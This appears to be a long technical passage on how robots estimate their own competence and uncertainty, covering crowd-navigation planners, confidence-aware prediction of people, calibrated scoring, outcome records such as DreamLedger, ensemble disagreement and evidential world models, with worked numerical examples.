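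The first planner's caution made it less safe. It planned as if nobody would make room, so it crept along the walls, where it couldn't move precisely enough to avoid collisions. A simpler planner drove straight towards the goal and changed only its speed. It was always safe by design, but it stopped moving forward when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre, or about 11 people in the 20-square-metre test area. Human operators steering the robot remotely did better than all the planners at every density.

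The robot's movements also affected how well people could cooperate with it. When its way was blocked, the best planner turned the robot on the spot to look for another route, which showed people that it was trying to get through. The simple planner stopped the robot instead. Trautman and colleagues note that people find a motionless robot hard to understand, because it might be switched off or waiting for them to pass.

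### Widening the margin after a surprise

A robot's model of people will always leave something out, so the robot needs to notice when the model stops working. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had a robot estimate this from how people moved. The robot assumes that a person heading for a known goal chooses each movement *u* with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>β*Q*(*u*)</sup>, where *Q* is higher for movements that lead more directly to the goal. If β is large, the model expects the person to take the direct route. If β is zero, it expects movements at random. (The β in the off-switch game worked the other way round, with larger values for more erratic people.)

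Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its model, not as a measure of how rational the person is. After each movement, the robot updates its belief *b* about β with Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid \beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid \beta')\, b(\beta')}$$

Suppose a person can go straight towards the goal, with *Q* = 0, or turn left or right, each with *Q* = −1. The robot considers only two values of β and starts with a 50% belief in each. If β = 3, the model works well, and the person goes straight 91% of the time and turns each way 4.5% of the time. If β = 0, each movement has a probability of one third.

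| What the robot has seen | Belief that the model works well | Predicted chance of a left turn next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 19% |
| Three steps straight ahead | 95% | 6% |
| Then one step to the left | 73% | 12% |
| Then a second step to the left | 27% | 25% |

While the person goes straight, the robot can pass close on the left. After the person takes two unexpected steps, the robot assigns a left turn four times the probability it did before, so it keeps further away. It doesn't need to know why the person turned, perhaps to avoid spilled coffee that the robot can't see.

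Fisac and colleagues tested their method with a simulated drone and 48 recorded walks by 16 people. The drone rejected any path with more than a 1% chance of a collision at any single moment. They compared this adaptive drone with one that always trusted its model and one that never did. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed about equally well. When people had to walk round a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone generally kept further from them than the other two did, and it reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a goal the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster. Constant distrust of the model was therefore no safer in these tests, and it was slower in two of the three.

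The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, and its model assumed that they wouldn't. The same assumption makes robots freeze in crowds. The 1% limit also allows a path's total risk to exceed 1%. For example, the drone would accept a path with five risky moments, each with an independent 0.9% chance of collision, for a total risk of 4.4%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic, but the drone kept replanning and could abandon a path as the risk grew.

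Later methods are faster and can handle more people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, followed thousands of possible future paths in parallel on a graphics chip, which let them update their prediction for one person about 125 times a second. They tested a real robot among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. At first it was too cautious, because the predictions filled most of the free space. The researchers fixed this by ruling out sudden fast movements by anyone standing still. But there were some near-misses, which they blamed on tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. They also found that people often adjusted their movements to the robot's, which made prediction harder.

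*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) takes these adjustments into account. Its method plans a path, simulates how people would react, and uses the prediction errors in the simulation to set new safety margins before planning again. The results depend on how realistic the simulated people are. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead adjusts its margins at each step from what the robot's sensors detect, so it can respond to real surprises, but only after they have begun. Both methods use conformal prediction, a way of setting error margins from past cases that a later section explains.

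### When stopping is the hazard

Engineers often treat stopping as the safe fallback. When a self-driving car can't continue, it should reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may not deserve to count as fully able to drive itself.

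A stop also becomes riskier the longer it lasts. Suppose a car stopped in a junction has a 0.5% chance of a collision each minute. The risk is 0.5% if an answer takes one minute and about 9.5% if it takes 20. Under the earlier rule for dangerous stops, with the outcomes weighted as before, the longer wait lowers the threshold for driving on from 94.5% to 85.5%. Before deciding to wait, a robot should therefore consider how long help is likely to take. The calculation covers only harm to the car and whoever hits it, so the threshold should be lower still if an ambulance is waiting behind.

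Needless braking can be dangerous too, especially at high speed. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once every 100,000 kilometres and has a false alarm once every 10,000. Even if it detects every real emergency, ten of every eleven emergency stops are needless. At 30 metres per second, a driver one second behind has a gap of 30 metres, but will cover 45 metres before braking if they take 1.5 seconds to react. If both vehicles then brake equally hard, the one behind will hit the one in front. Uber's engineers considered needless braking serious enough to delay the Tempe car's brakes by a second, though their decision doesn't establish how often it causes crashes.

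Slowing gently at the first sign of doubt gives the drivers behind more time to react and lets the robot gather more information. If it still can't continue, it can leave the lane before it stops. When Waymo suspended its service during the blackout, it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups so they wouldn't add to the congestion.

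## How can a robot learn from its own successes and failures where to doubt itself?

A delivery robot that crosses the same campus every day can gather evidence about its own reliability by recording each situation, what its model predicted and what then happened. A second model can learn from these records to predict when the first will fail. For example, if the first model looks for gaps in the traffic, the second might learn that the first tends to miss cyclists at hidden crossings when the sun is low. The second model only has to recognise the circumstances in which crossings go wrong, so it doesn't need to be able to cross a road.

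### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Training adjusts the second model until it scores well on past outcomes, so the score has to favour true probabilities. Suppose the robot succeeds at a certain kind of crossing with probability *p*, and the model reports a confidence of *q*. The Brier score is then (1 − *q*)² after a success and *q*² after a failure, and its average is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

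Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *p*, so any other report gets a worse average score. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this one in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

The plain difference between confidence and outcome looks like a reasonable alternative, but it rewards exaggeration. If the robot's true success rate is 90%, the averages are:

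| Reported confidence | Average squared difference | Average plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A model trained on the plain difference would learn to report 100% wherever the robot succeeds more than half the time.

The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), doesn't depend on the model's prediction for this kind of crossing. But the model can lower the term's average across all crossings by telling different kinds apart, as the hedge-aware robot did, so training on the Brier score also encourages discrimination.

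### A drone that learned which images to distrust

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, applied this method to a small drone flying through a forest with a single forward-facing camera. The drone's main software estimated the distance to each tree and used these estimates to choose among 78 possible paths, each 5 metres long. To find out when this went wrong, the researchers added a stereo camera on data-gathering flights, since its two lenses measure depth better. They ran the planner on both sets of distances and recorded the fraction of paths that it had correctly marked as clear or blocked using the single camera. This gave them 60,000 images with known results, without labelling any by hand.

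The second model learned to predict, from an image and the recent motion, how unreliable the main software would be on that image before the software had processed it. The researchers discarded the held-out images with the worst predicted reliability and measured the depth error in the rest. The error fell more than when they discarded images by the main software's own uncertainty. When they repeated the test with two other depth programs, the less accurate one was hardly better than chance at identifying its own bad images, but the second model still worked well.

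When the score rose above 0.5 in flight, the drone moved sideways, up or down without turning, for about three seconds or until its images improved. The researchers chose this fallback because they knew that rotation and glare spoiled the depth estimates. The drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before its pilot had to prevent a crash. Popular Science's *Robots Are Getting A Sense Of Self-Doubt* described these flights as more than twice as long as those without introspection. Part of the improvement came from the fallback, which gave the drone better images. If the drone had only hovered in the glare, its scores might have stayed high.

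The score of 0.5 reflected how badly the depth estimates would mislead the planner, not a 50% chance of crashing, so an engineer would have to calibrate it against actual crashes before using it in the cost threshold. That is difficult because serious failures are rare. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) addresses this by first predicting perception errors from the image, then predicting failures from those errors. Suppose a robot misjudges depth in one image in 50, and one such mistake in 50 leads to a crash. In 5,000 images it will have about 100 depth errors to learn from but only two crashes. Splitting the problem this way helps only if the errors the robot records are the ones that cause the crashes.

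### Remembering places

A robot that works in the same building for months can learn, without analysing images, where it tends to fail. In *The STRANDS Project* (2016), robots logged the duration and success of every trip between neighbouring points on their map. They planned routes that favoured quick, reliable segments and avoided places where they had got stuck.

Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, kept such a record for a car's pedestrian detector. At each place on a route, they counted a correct detection as a success and a missed pedestrian or false alarm as a failure. They first assumed that all success rates between 0 and 100% were equally plausible, then used the counts to calculate how plausible each rate was.

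This method takes account of how much evidence the car has. Suppose the car should drive itself only where the detector's true success rate is above 60%. At a place where the detector has succeeded in three of four attempts, there is a 34% chance that its true rate is 60% or lower. At a place where it has succeeded in 30 of 40, the chance is only 3%, although the observed rate is 75% at both. If driving with a poor detector is three times as bad as a needless handover to a person, the car should hand over when this chance exceeds 25%, so it should hand over at the first place and drive itself at the second.

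The researchers tested the method on 60 km of driving in Milton Keynes, England, where a car had followed the same route eight times over six months. One version used all past outcomes from a place, and the other used only those from images that resembled the current one, for example in lighting. When the car drove itself for half the route with the simpler of two detectors, the first version wrongly chose to drive in 18.4% of cases and the second in 15.9%. In a separate comparison, tripling the penalty for wrongly driving halved these errors for the second version, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but reduced the share of the route that the car drove itself from 41% to 24%.

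Some failures recurred at particular places, such as a bicycle rack that the detector kept mistaking for a person. But the car's decisions about when to hand over control were too erratic for real handovers. With the more advanced detector, the car switched between driving and handing over about once a metre, while a person can need 15 seconds to take control and 40 seconds to steer steadily. The version based only on place could at least warn the driver before the trip began.

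The outcomes were also imperfect. A laser-based detector, not a person, labelled each detection as correct or incorrect. By this standard, the more advanced camera detector made mistakes in more images than the simpler one, but the researchers suspected that the advanced detector was finding pedestrians the laser had missed. If so, a car that learned from these outcomes would learn to doubt its camera detector when it was correct.

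### Checking what the software takes for granted

A record of places doesn't help a robot in a new place, so Cao and colleagues instead recorded whether the assumptions behind a robot's software held. A navigation program might assume, for example, that the camera image is clear, that obstacles stay still and that the wheels turn at the expected speed. In their method, *assumption-alignment tracking*, small programs check these assumptions while the robot works, and others check its progress. The robot then finds past moments when the checks gave similar results, and how much longer than planned it took to finish from there.

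Suppose a robot has worked for 60 seconds, expects to need another 90 and has a deadline of 220 seconds. In the five most similar past cases, the remaining work took 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3 times as long as planned. Multiplying the 90 seconds by these ratios and adding the 60 already spent gives total times of 150, 168, 195, 240 and 330 seconds. Three of the five meet the deadline, so the robot's confidence would be 60% if all five cases counted equally, but the actual method gives closer matches more weight.

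In simulated mazes, runs with more violated assumptions took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The researchers also tested a real robot arm that arranged coloured blocks, using 30 runs for training and 30 for testing. In both settings, the assumption checks separated successes from failures earlier than the progress checks did. They also reacted faster when the researchers added camera noise a minute into a maze run. The assumption checks lowered the robot's confidence immediately, while the progress checks still reflected its good first minute.

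The method had trouble with faults unlike those in its records. When the researchers damaged a simulated robot's steering more severely than in any training run, the checks detected the problem. But the closest past cases were milder, so the robot continued to predict success long after it had begun driving in circles. In another trial, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The check for moving objects was faulty, and the assumption checks alone still predicted success, but the progress checks revealed the problem within 30 to 40 seconds. The checks for the navigation robot also required about 2,700 lines of code, compared with 1,100 for the software that drove it.

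In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich added another model to predict whether the robot's self-assessment was correct. This model used the similarity of past cases, the robot's confidence in its prediction, the share of the task already done, and the time or other resources used so far as a share of the predicted total. On the robot arm, it reduced ECE from 24.4 to 2.6 percentage points. Platt scaling, the simple correction curve from an earlier section, did slightly better, reducing ECE to 1.8 points.

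The added model's AUROC was 0.948, against 0.774 for the original self-assessment, but the two figures measure different things. The original had to separate successful tasks from failed ones, while the added model had to separate correct assessments from incorrect ones, with a correct prediction of failure counted as a correct assessment. The added model also needed extra outcome data for training. When the researchers gave that data to the original model instead, its AUROC rose to 0.886 on the arm and reached 0.985 in simulated navigation.

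### Finding the part at fault

A robot may know that it fails at three crossings in ten without knowing which part of its software is causing the failures. The five questions that Israelsen and colleagues ask about their doughnut truck can help find the cause. Their approach, *factorized machine self-confidence*, turns each question into a factor that compares one aspect of the truck's decision-making with a standard set by its user.

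| Factor | What it assesses | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the software turned the user's wishes into the right goal | Unclear instructions |
| Model and data validity | Whether the model matches what the truck observes | A coarser model of roads and time |
| Solver quality | Whether the planner's approximations are good enough | Fewer simulated moves during planning |
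| Expected outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet the user's standard | A distant extra stop or a tighter deadline |
| Historical performance and experience | What past attempts suggest | No attempts, or poor results on the same roads |

The factors affect one another. A more detailed model of the roads may match the world better, but it gives the planner more to compute, so solver quality can fall unless the planner gets more time.

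Israelsen and colleagues have so far worked out in detail how to compute two of the five factors, solver quality and expected outcomes. To assess expected outcomes, the truck can simulate its plan many times and compare the results with the standard. But the simulations rely on the truck's own model of the world, and if that model is wrong, they can all show the delivery succeeding when it will fail. The factor that should detect this problem is one of the three whose computation has not been worked out in detail.

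They also doubt that engineers could check every assumption directly. A complex robot depends on a huge number of assumptions, and checking them all might take more computing than the robot's main software. A broken assumption may also change the chance of success only slightly.

### Keeping accounts of a world model

DreamLedger, Li and colleagues' system, records how often a world model's predictions come true. When the planner is about to rely on a prediction, DreamLedger stores it as a *claim*, with a rule for deciding later whether it was right. For a robot arm pushing a block, the claim might be that the block will stop within 4 cm of a certain point. The tolerance has to allow for random variation in where objects stop. In these experiments that variation was about 3.4 cm, so even an otherwise accurate model would have failed about half the time with a tolerance of 2.5 cm.

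Once the robot can see the result, it *settles* the claim as right or wrong. It stores the outcome by condition, region and prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the model was predicting. Claims about a cluttered corridor two seconds ahead are therefore recorded separately from claims about an open corridor half a second ahead. If the robot never sees the outcome, the claim stays open. A later section covers what a robot misses when it refuses to act.

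A wrong measurement can make a correct prediction look like a failure. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, but the camera independently mislocates the block in one case in ten. Only about 81% of the recorded predictions will match the measurements, and with the arm's threshold of 82%, the robot would stop relying on a model that is good enough. DreamLedger therefore settles a claim only if the robot has a reliable estimate of its own position. It also allows for known measurement error and discards any outcome that it still can't attribute. But discarding outcomes could remove some of the model's worst failures from the record, because poor light might spoil both the prediction and the measurement.

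Dividing the record so finely leaves few outcomes in each group. After 60 simulated drone flights, only six or seven of the 39 groups had at least 25 outcomes. If the exact group has fewer than 25, DreamLedger tries broader groups that combine conditions, regions or horizons, and uses the first with at least 25. For example, it might have only eight outcomes for two-second predictions near a particular doorway, but 60 for the whole cluttered part of the building. If 48 of those 60 were right, it would start from 80%. If no group has 25 outcomes, it starts from a neutral 50% and relies on its other signals.

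Grouping outcomes helps only if the groups reflect real differences. In simulated navigation, grouping them by condition, region and horizon clearly improved the risk-coverage curve, while grouping them at random did no better than pooling them all.

DreamLedger combines the history with current signals into an estimate, called *credit*, of the probability that the prediction is right:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w_1 q + w_2 \log(1+n) + w_3 W + w_4 h + w_5 u + w_6 \kappa)$$

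Here *q* is the share of past claims that were right, *n* is their number, and *W* is the width of a 95% interval around *q*. The interval runs from 61% to 91% if 20 of 25 claims were right, and from 75% to 84% if 200 of 250 were. The signal *h* comes from a small network that is trained on settled claims and reads the world model's internal state. The other two signals are the world model's own confidence, *u*, and a measure of its consistency, κ. DreamLedger learns the weights *w* from earlier outcomes, and the function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>) turns the total into a probability. If the credit is below the threshold, the robot relies on a shorter prediction or looks again.

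### Refusing the right predictions

A robot that relies on fewer predictions will usually have fewer of them fail, even if it chooses at random which ones to refuse. Li and colleagues therefore compared DreamLedger with a policy that refused predictions equally often but at random. In a repeat of their simulated arm experiment with ten new random seeds, the share of used predictions that failed was 4.8 percentage points lower with DreamLedger (95% interval 0.8 to 8.7). DreamLedger also made about 0.28 fewer probes (extra touches to learn more about an object) per attempt. Its task completion rate was 2.9 points higher, but the interval included zero (−0.8 to 6.7). The improvement was clear only when the researchers added the original ten seeds, which gave a difference of 3.8 points (1.0 to 6.7).

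In simulated navigation, DreamLedger's advantage over random refusal in failures per prediction was only 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero in the stricter of two analyses. DreamLedger did reach its goal 6 points more often, while random refusal relied on far fewer predictions.

The long-term record also had drawbacks. A navigation system that judged each prediction only by current signals had 2.2 points more failures per prediction used than DreamLedger at the same refusal rate, but it reached its goal 8 points more often. In the arm tasks, such a system succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 90% for DreamLedger, but made nearly twice as many probes. The researchers estimate that DreamLedger is the better choice unless one unfinished task is as bad as about 110 failed predictions in navigation, or about 14 in the arm tasks.

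Reducing failed predictions also does not necessarily reduce accidents. With the weakest of three world models, DreamLedger cut a simulated drone's failed predictions by 62% compared with a drone that trusted every prediction. Both drones reached their goal 68.3% of the time, and the researchers detected no difference in collisions.

A simpler method may provide much of the benefit. In navigation, counting successes and failures in each group, as Gurău and colleagues did at each place, worked about as well as DreamLedger when the robot had a long record. After only three or ten warm-up episodes, counting alone made the robot refuse much more often than DreamLedger did, and the robot reached its goal 9 to 12 percentage points less often.

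### The arm on a real table

Li and colleagues also ran DreamLedger on a real arm that pushed objects across a table. It logged 1,062 uses of a prediction, settled 949 of them and discarded 108. The other five were still open when their episodes ended. The researchers could reconstruct every use from the log, which would help an engineer investigate an accident. But the tolerance was 9 cm, and almost every warm-up prediction came true, so the arm had little reason to doubt its model.

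They then tightened the tolerance to 4 cm and used the plain success rate as the credit, with a threshold of 81.6%. In one attempt, the arm began with 52 correct predictions out of 52 for cylinders. After one more success, 12 predictions in a row failed. This lowered the success rate to 53 out of 65, or 81.5%, so the arm refused the next prediction. It had only one action left and did not finish the task. With 25 warm-up successes instead of 52, six failures would have been enough. A long record of success delays doubt when conditions change, but it also keeps the robot from overreacting to one unlucky push.

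The main comparison had 21 attempts for each policy. The random policy refused 48% of predictions about irregular and slippery objects, and none about other objects.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Failed predictions per attempt | Probes per attempt | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamLedger | 18 of 21 | 1.19 | 3.24 | 163 s |
| Never refuse | 20 of 21 | 1.19 | 0 | 117 s |
| Refuse at random | 21 of 21 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 105 s |

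DreamLedger was the slowest policy and completed the fewest tasks, though with so few attempts the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. Its refusals were mostly sensible, since 61 of the 68 involved the irregular and slippery objects, which had the worst records at the start. The problem was partly its fallback, a probe that at first moved too short a distance and could stop before it touched a slippery object. In two attempts, the arm used all 14 of its actions on probes.

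After the researchers lengthened the probe, DreamLedger completed all 11 of its remaining attempts. It averaged 0.73 failed predictions per attempt, compared with 1.58 for the policy that never refused. But the arm also made predictions about its probes, and counting those raises DreamLedger's figure to 1.64.

The threshold was also based on the earlier timings of 4 seconds for a look and 21.7 seconds for a failed prediction. The lengthened probe took 27.4 seconds on average, slightly longer than an ordinary push. Since it took longer than the failure it might prevent, it couldn't save time at any level of doubt, so the arm should never have refused if saving time was the only goal.

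## How can a learned model tell that it has too little experience?

A record of outcomes, such as DreamLedger's, helps only where the robot has already acted and seen the result. On the first morning of snow, a delivery robot has no record of crossing streets in snow. Its world model still makes a prediction for every crossing, so the robot needs a way to estimate how much experience supports each prediction. Researchers have tried to estimate this from the spread of the prediction, the disagreement between several models, and the amount of evidence a model has gathered.

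### Why a sharp prediction proves little

The usual measure of spread is *entropy*. If a model gives the possible outcomes the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is zero if one outcome gets all the probability, and highest if all outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose the robot has crossed one road thousands of times, and drivers there brake for it half the time. A good model gives braking a probability of 50%, so the entropy is 1 bit, and more experience won't lower it. On the snowy street, the model might extrapolate from dry streets and assign 98% to a clean crossing and 1% each to stalling and sliding, which gives an entropy of only 0.16 bits. A robot that used entropy to measure its doubt would therefore hesitate at the familiar road but not at the snowy street.

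A model can have too little experience of a situation even when nothing about it looks strange. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be familiar with a scene and with an action but never have seen them together, and that its prediction for the pair can still be sharp.

### Disagreement between models

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on the same task. Where data are plentiful, every model has to fit them, so the models agree. Elsewhere they extrapolate, and their predictions tend to differ because each model started from different random settings. Engineers can increase the variety by *bootstrapping*, which gives each model a random resample of the data. A resample as large as the original dataset leaves out about 37% of the examples and repeats some others.

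Disagreement between models is a better measure of ignorance than entropy is, but only if engineers separate it from chance. Suppose five models predict how far the robot will slide when it brakes. On wet leaves, all five predict an average of 50 cm with a standard deviation of 20 cm, because the distance varies that much. On snow, they predict 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 cm, each with a standard deviation of zero. The total variance is 400 cm² in both cases, but more data would reduce it only on the snow. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the variance of an ensemble's predictions combines chance and ignorance, and that researchers have interpreted it as either or both.

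### A robot that speeds up as it learns

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) describes an early use of disagreement on real robots. A robot that learns from its own collisions has to have some, but a collision at high speed can wreck it. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues wanted the robot to collide at low speed while it had little experience, and to speed up as it learned.

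Their ensemble looked at a camera image and a planned movement, and each network gave a score *f* for the risk of collision. Before converting the average score into a probability with the usual formula, *L*(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>), the robot added a multiple λ of the networks' disagreement to it:

$$\tilde{P} = L\left(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda\sqrt{\text{Var}[f]}\right)$$

It then chose the plan with the lowest cost,

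$$C = C_{\text{task}} + \tilde{P} \times c\,v^2$$

where *v* is the speed, *C*<sub>task</sub> penalises missing the target speed, and *c* sets how bad collisions are. A collision at half the speed costs a quarter as much, so a robot in doubt has good reason to slow down.

To see the effect, take an average score of −3, λ = 2, *c* = 10 and a target of 1.6 metres per second, and let *C*<sub>task</sub> be the squared difference from the target:

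| Disagreement (standard deviation of *f*) | Cautious probability of collision | Cheapest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.09 m/s |
| 1 | 27% | 0.43 m/s |
| 2 | 73% | 0.19 m/s |

The robot measures disagreement in the scores rather than in the probabilities because very different scores can give nearly the same probability. For example, scores of −15 and −5 both correspond to a collision probability below 1%.

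In simulation, a drone that ignored disagreement approached its target speed but crashed at high speed while it learned. A drone that took disagreement into account crashed at lower speeds, though with too large a λ it also learned the task more slowly. To check whether the drone was safer because it slowed down at the right times or only because it was slower everywhere, Kahn and colleagues replaced the disagreement with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 reduced performance without improving safety, and a constant of 100 made the drone much safer but much worse at its task.

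They also tested a real drone, using five networks instead of the simulation's 50 so that it could react in time. In one series of flights, it passed the obstacle slowly, then hit it when flying faster, and then got round it at high speed. Over five repeats, a drone that took the networks' disagreement into account had substantially fewer collisions than one that didn't, but it ended up worse at the task. Kahn and colleagues suspect that overly pessimistic estimates may have held it back, and warn that a robot with such estimates will be "perpetually scared". A small real car that took disagreement into account had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than one that didn't, at a similar average speed, but this is weak evidence because each version had only two repeats.

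### Subtracting doubt from reward

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible. In the *offline* version, the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings, often by practising inside a world model. It can't try anything in reality, and practice inside the model favours actions whose results the model overrates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard remedy, known as *pessimism*, which subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty *u* from the predicted reward *r*:

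$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda u$$

*MOPO* (2020) proved a guarantee for this method. The trained policy earns at least as much in reality as any other policy would, minus 2λ times the uncertainty that other policy would encounter. Suppose λ = 1, one policy would earn 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and another would earn 14 with an uncertainty of 5. The two lower bounds are 10 − 2 = 8 and 14 − 10 = 4, so the trained policy earns at least 8. The proof requires *u* to be a valid bound on the model's error, and disagreement between neural networks isn't guaranteed to be one.

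The choice of λ decides which mistake the robot makes. Suppose it compares three routes:

| Route | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | True reward | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 8 | 0.2 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.8 | **7.6** |
| Seldom used | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.0 | **8.5** | 7.5 |
| Never used | 12 | 5 | 3 | **9.5** | 7.0 | 2.0 |

With the smallest λ, the robot trusts the model's wrong prediction about the route it has never used. With the largest λ, it keeps to its usual route and misses a better one.

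*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) found the same pattern when it trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the world model by exploiting the model's errors. A λ of 1.0 worked well, and 2.0 or more made the policy too conservative. These values won't carry over to other robots, because λ depends on the units of reward and uncertainty. The best value also varies with the task. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the strength of the penalty hardly mattered in a simple navigation task. Imagined practice was more useful in a running task with rare rewards, so a heavy penalty could lose some of that benefit.

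Disagreement doesn't detect every unfamiliar input, and may not need to. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uncertainty penalties were good at finding where a model's predictions were wrong, but less accurate at finding inputs far from the training data. A model can sometimes predict well in a new place, so a robot has little reason to avoid a place just because it is new.

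### Finding the cautious action without being told

Kahn and colleagues built into their penalty formula the knowledge that slow collisions are less harmful. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) wanted software to learn for itself which actions are cautious. In their first task, the software saw a handwritten digit and earned 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. An eleventh action, which amounted to asking for help, always earned 0.25. When a single network was then shown pictures of clothing, it asked for help less than 2% of the time and otherwise labeled them as digits.

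To fix this, they trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards and used a method called *k-of-N*, which repeatedly draws *N* networks at random and improves the policy under the *k* that predict the worst results for it. Suppose four networks predict rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for calling a boot a zero, and all four predict 0.25 for asking. The average for the guess is 0.5, so a policy that maximises the average would guess. 1-of-4 uses only the worst prediction, which is 0 for guessing and 0.25 for asking, so its policy asks.

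When the researchers prepared a 1-of-20 policy for each picture separately, it asked for help with 89% of the clothing, 68% of the handwritten letters and 2% of the digits. The letters it didn't ask about tended to resemble digits, such as *o* and *s*. A single policy prepared for all the clothing pictures at once asked for help with only 29% of them, because a network that is pessimistic about one picture may be optimistic about another.

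The software learned that asking was safe without being told. The reward for asking never varied, so the networks' predictions of it agreed even for pictures unlike any they had seen. But learning this takes experience. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, networks trained on only 1% of the digits hadn't yet learned that asking was reliably rewarded, and the pessimistic policies were no more cautious than the others. A robot with very little experience may therefore not have learned enough to be careful.

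Mohammedalamen and colleagues also built a simple driving game in which obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training. After training, they moved some onto the road. Ordinary policies kept driving at almost full speed. Pessimistic ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of their networks had generalised from obstacles in a ditch to obstacles on the road. The method assumes that the software has an exact model of how its actions move the car and that only the rewards are uncertain, but a real robot on snow faces uncertainty about both.

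### When an imagined path returns to familiar ground

Many robots now plan with world models that compress camera images into an internal state and then predict many steps ahead without new images. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement between networks still shows when such a model has too little experience. On four simulated tasks, they had a widely used type of world model predict 50 steps ahead, then carried out the same actions in the simulator. They measured disagreement among five networks that each predicted the next internal state.

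When the model started from unfamiliar situations, disagreement among its five networks was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar situations. The gap between the imagined and actual body positions kept growing, though. The imagined paths had drifted towards states common in training, where the networks agreed. In the same way, a robot on snow could begin by imagining a slide and a few steps later imagine itself on dry pavement. The model also predicted more reward than the actions earned, probably because the common states were those of a well-trained robot doing well. A penalty on disagreement would miss most of these errors. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone can't fix the problem and that the world models may have to change.

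### Counting evidence

The Lucid World Model, which Wen and colleagues introduced in September 2026, builds an estimate of experience into the prediction itself. It suits world models that describe the next state with variables that each take one of *K* values. For each value, the network outputs an amount of evidence *e*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is never negative. The sum of these amounts is the total evidence *S*, and the doubt is

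$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}$$

The constant *W*, usually 2, is the amount of evidence that brings doubt down to one half. The predicted probability of each value is then

$$p_i = (1-u)\frac{e_i}{S} + \frac{u}{K}$$

Wen and colleagues call *u* doubt. It is the share of the prediction that no experience supports, not the probability that the robot will fail.

In the paper's main example, a robot has taken an action eight times in the same situation. Of the three possible results, the first occurred six times, the second twice and the third never. If the evidence equals these counts, *S* = 8, *u* = 2/10 = 0.2, and the predicted probabilities are 67%, 27% and 7%. For an action the robot has never taken there, *S* = 0, *u* = 1, and each result has a predicted probability of one third.

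A standard model such as DreamerV3 mixes a fixed 1% of equal probabilities into every prediction. This amounts to fixing *u* = 2/(2 + *S*) at 0.01, which gives *S* = 198. The model therefore acts as if it had 198 units of evidence for every transition, including those it has never seen. With the probabilities above, the expected squared error is 0.044 for a belief based on eight units and 0.0024 for one based on 198, so after eight trials the robot would underestimate its expected squared error by a factor of 18.

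Training a model to predict well doesn't make *S* match its experience. Evidence of 6, 2 and 0 gives exactly the same prediction as evidence of 132.7, 52.7 and 12.7, although the totals are 8 and 198. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each variable:

$$\mathcal{L}_u = \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(e + W/K)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(W/K)\big)$$

Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, which represents a belief about unknown probabilities, and KL measures how far that belief is from one with no evidence. For any given prediction, the penalty grows with *S*. Predicting observed transitions well requires some evidence, so the evidence for them stays up. Elsewhere, the penalty pulls it towards zero. In the example, a β of 0.1 raises the doubt from 0.2 to about 0.24.

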